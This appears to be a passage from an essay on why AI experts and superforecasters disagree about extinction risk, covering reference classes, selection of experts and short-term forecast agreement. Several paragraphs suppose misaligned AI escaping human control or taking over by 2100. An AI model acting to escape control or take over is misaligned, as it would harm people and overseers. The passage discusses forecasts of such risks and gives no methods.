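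There is little evidence about the motives of future AI systems, and people interpret it differently. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how relevant it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Current behaviour is some evidence, but it can't show what a system would do once nobody could stop it. Kokotajlo rejected Patel's suggestion that he expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. He expected humanity to lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slowed down substantially, and that outcome is a catastrophe only if the definition includes permanent loss of control.

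The *Roots* sceptics were less inclined to think that AI systems would develop goals leading to human extinction. They were also more inclined to think that killing everyone would stay difficult and that society would respond to the danger. Some thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence. LEAP's participants disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before 10% of humanity died. This disagreement matters less over six months, because governments seldom respond that quickly and there may be no smaller disaster first.

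### Who has to prove what

The groups also differed in what they expected to happen by default. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence for any prediction of rapid extinction. The concerned group started from the loss of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought humanity's prospects would be poor once AI was much more capable than people. The choice of starting point can matter as much as any evidence about current systems. In Freitas-Groff's comparison of reference classes, the average extinction risk was over 1,000 times as high when based on the arrival of a more intelligent species as when based on asteroids and other suggested dangers.

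A person's default also affects which outcome they break into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before. The probability of catastrophe is then $0.3^6$, or 0.07%. But if survival requires six things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable by itself, but they can't both be right. An estimator who has done one calculation should try the other and work out which steps are inconsistent.

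A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the concerned group's summary of its own case began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that case left this claim out, so the two groups may have understood each other slightly less well than the study suggests.

The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Another commenter defended the sceptics, arguing that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception. A third thought the concerned group needed such arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. Both points seem right. Forecasting something unprecedented requires theory, but the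 lack of precedent doesn't make the theory reliable, which is a reason for middling probabilities rather than extreme ones.

The same reluctance to rely on models appeared in the XPT. Researchers put the superforecasters' predictions, such as how fast computing would get cheaper, into a well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' direct forecasts were later than the dates the model produced. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but correcting its inputs alone could not have changed their minds.

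### Who becomes an expert

People often study AI risk because they are worried about it. For example, ten of 100 equally well-informed researchers might think the risk is 20%, while the other 90 think it is 1%. If five of the ten but only two of the 90 go into AI safety, the median estimate among the field's seven experts is 20%, while the median among all 100 researchers is 1%. A survey of the seven would misrepresent what informed people think, even though nobody reasoned badly.

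The *Roots* study selected its participants even more strongly, in order to compare groups that disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. The factor of 170 therefore measures the gap between two camps, not between typical experts and typical superforecasters. In the XPT, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may also have been unusual.

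Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often safe. That habit would hurt their accuracy if AI caused abrupt change. Superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress the most, whereas Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who have an obvious motive to exaggerate, had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18. This is evidence against superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress, but weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

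Good forecasters who take an interest in AI can arrive at high numbers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members have excellent records, gave about a 28% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Samotsvety's forecasters also once gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, subject to some conditions. Studying AI may have convinced them, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already worried.

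Personality and social ties could also matter. The sceptics in the *Roots* study spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers can be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have changed their mind because of new evidence. But it also makes agreement among eleven peers much weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent judges.

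### Agreement about the next few months

The XPT's experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. LEAP has found similar short-term agreement. In spring 2026, the two groups' median forecasts for AI's time horizon at the end of the year were almost identical, and both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Their forecasts for a disaster that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage imply about a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

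Experts and superforecasters can agree and still be wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had previously underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models. Forecasts also differ within each group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on near-term tests than those who expected it later.

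Both groups consider a catastrophe in the next six months very unlikely. If the risk is spread evenly over the forecast period, the XPT forecasts imply at most a 0.03% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity in those six months. But the experts' probability is 35 times the superforecasters', and for a government deciding whether to pay for a precaution, that ratio can matter more than the tiny difference in percentage points.

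Christiano is an exception even to this limited agreement. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If his figure of around 10% for the year were spread evenly, there would be a 95% chance of reaching June 2027 without a takeover, so six months without one would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Whether AI is doing most of the research at a leading company by then would be more informative, although it would mainly test his view of how fast AI will progress.
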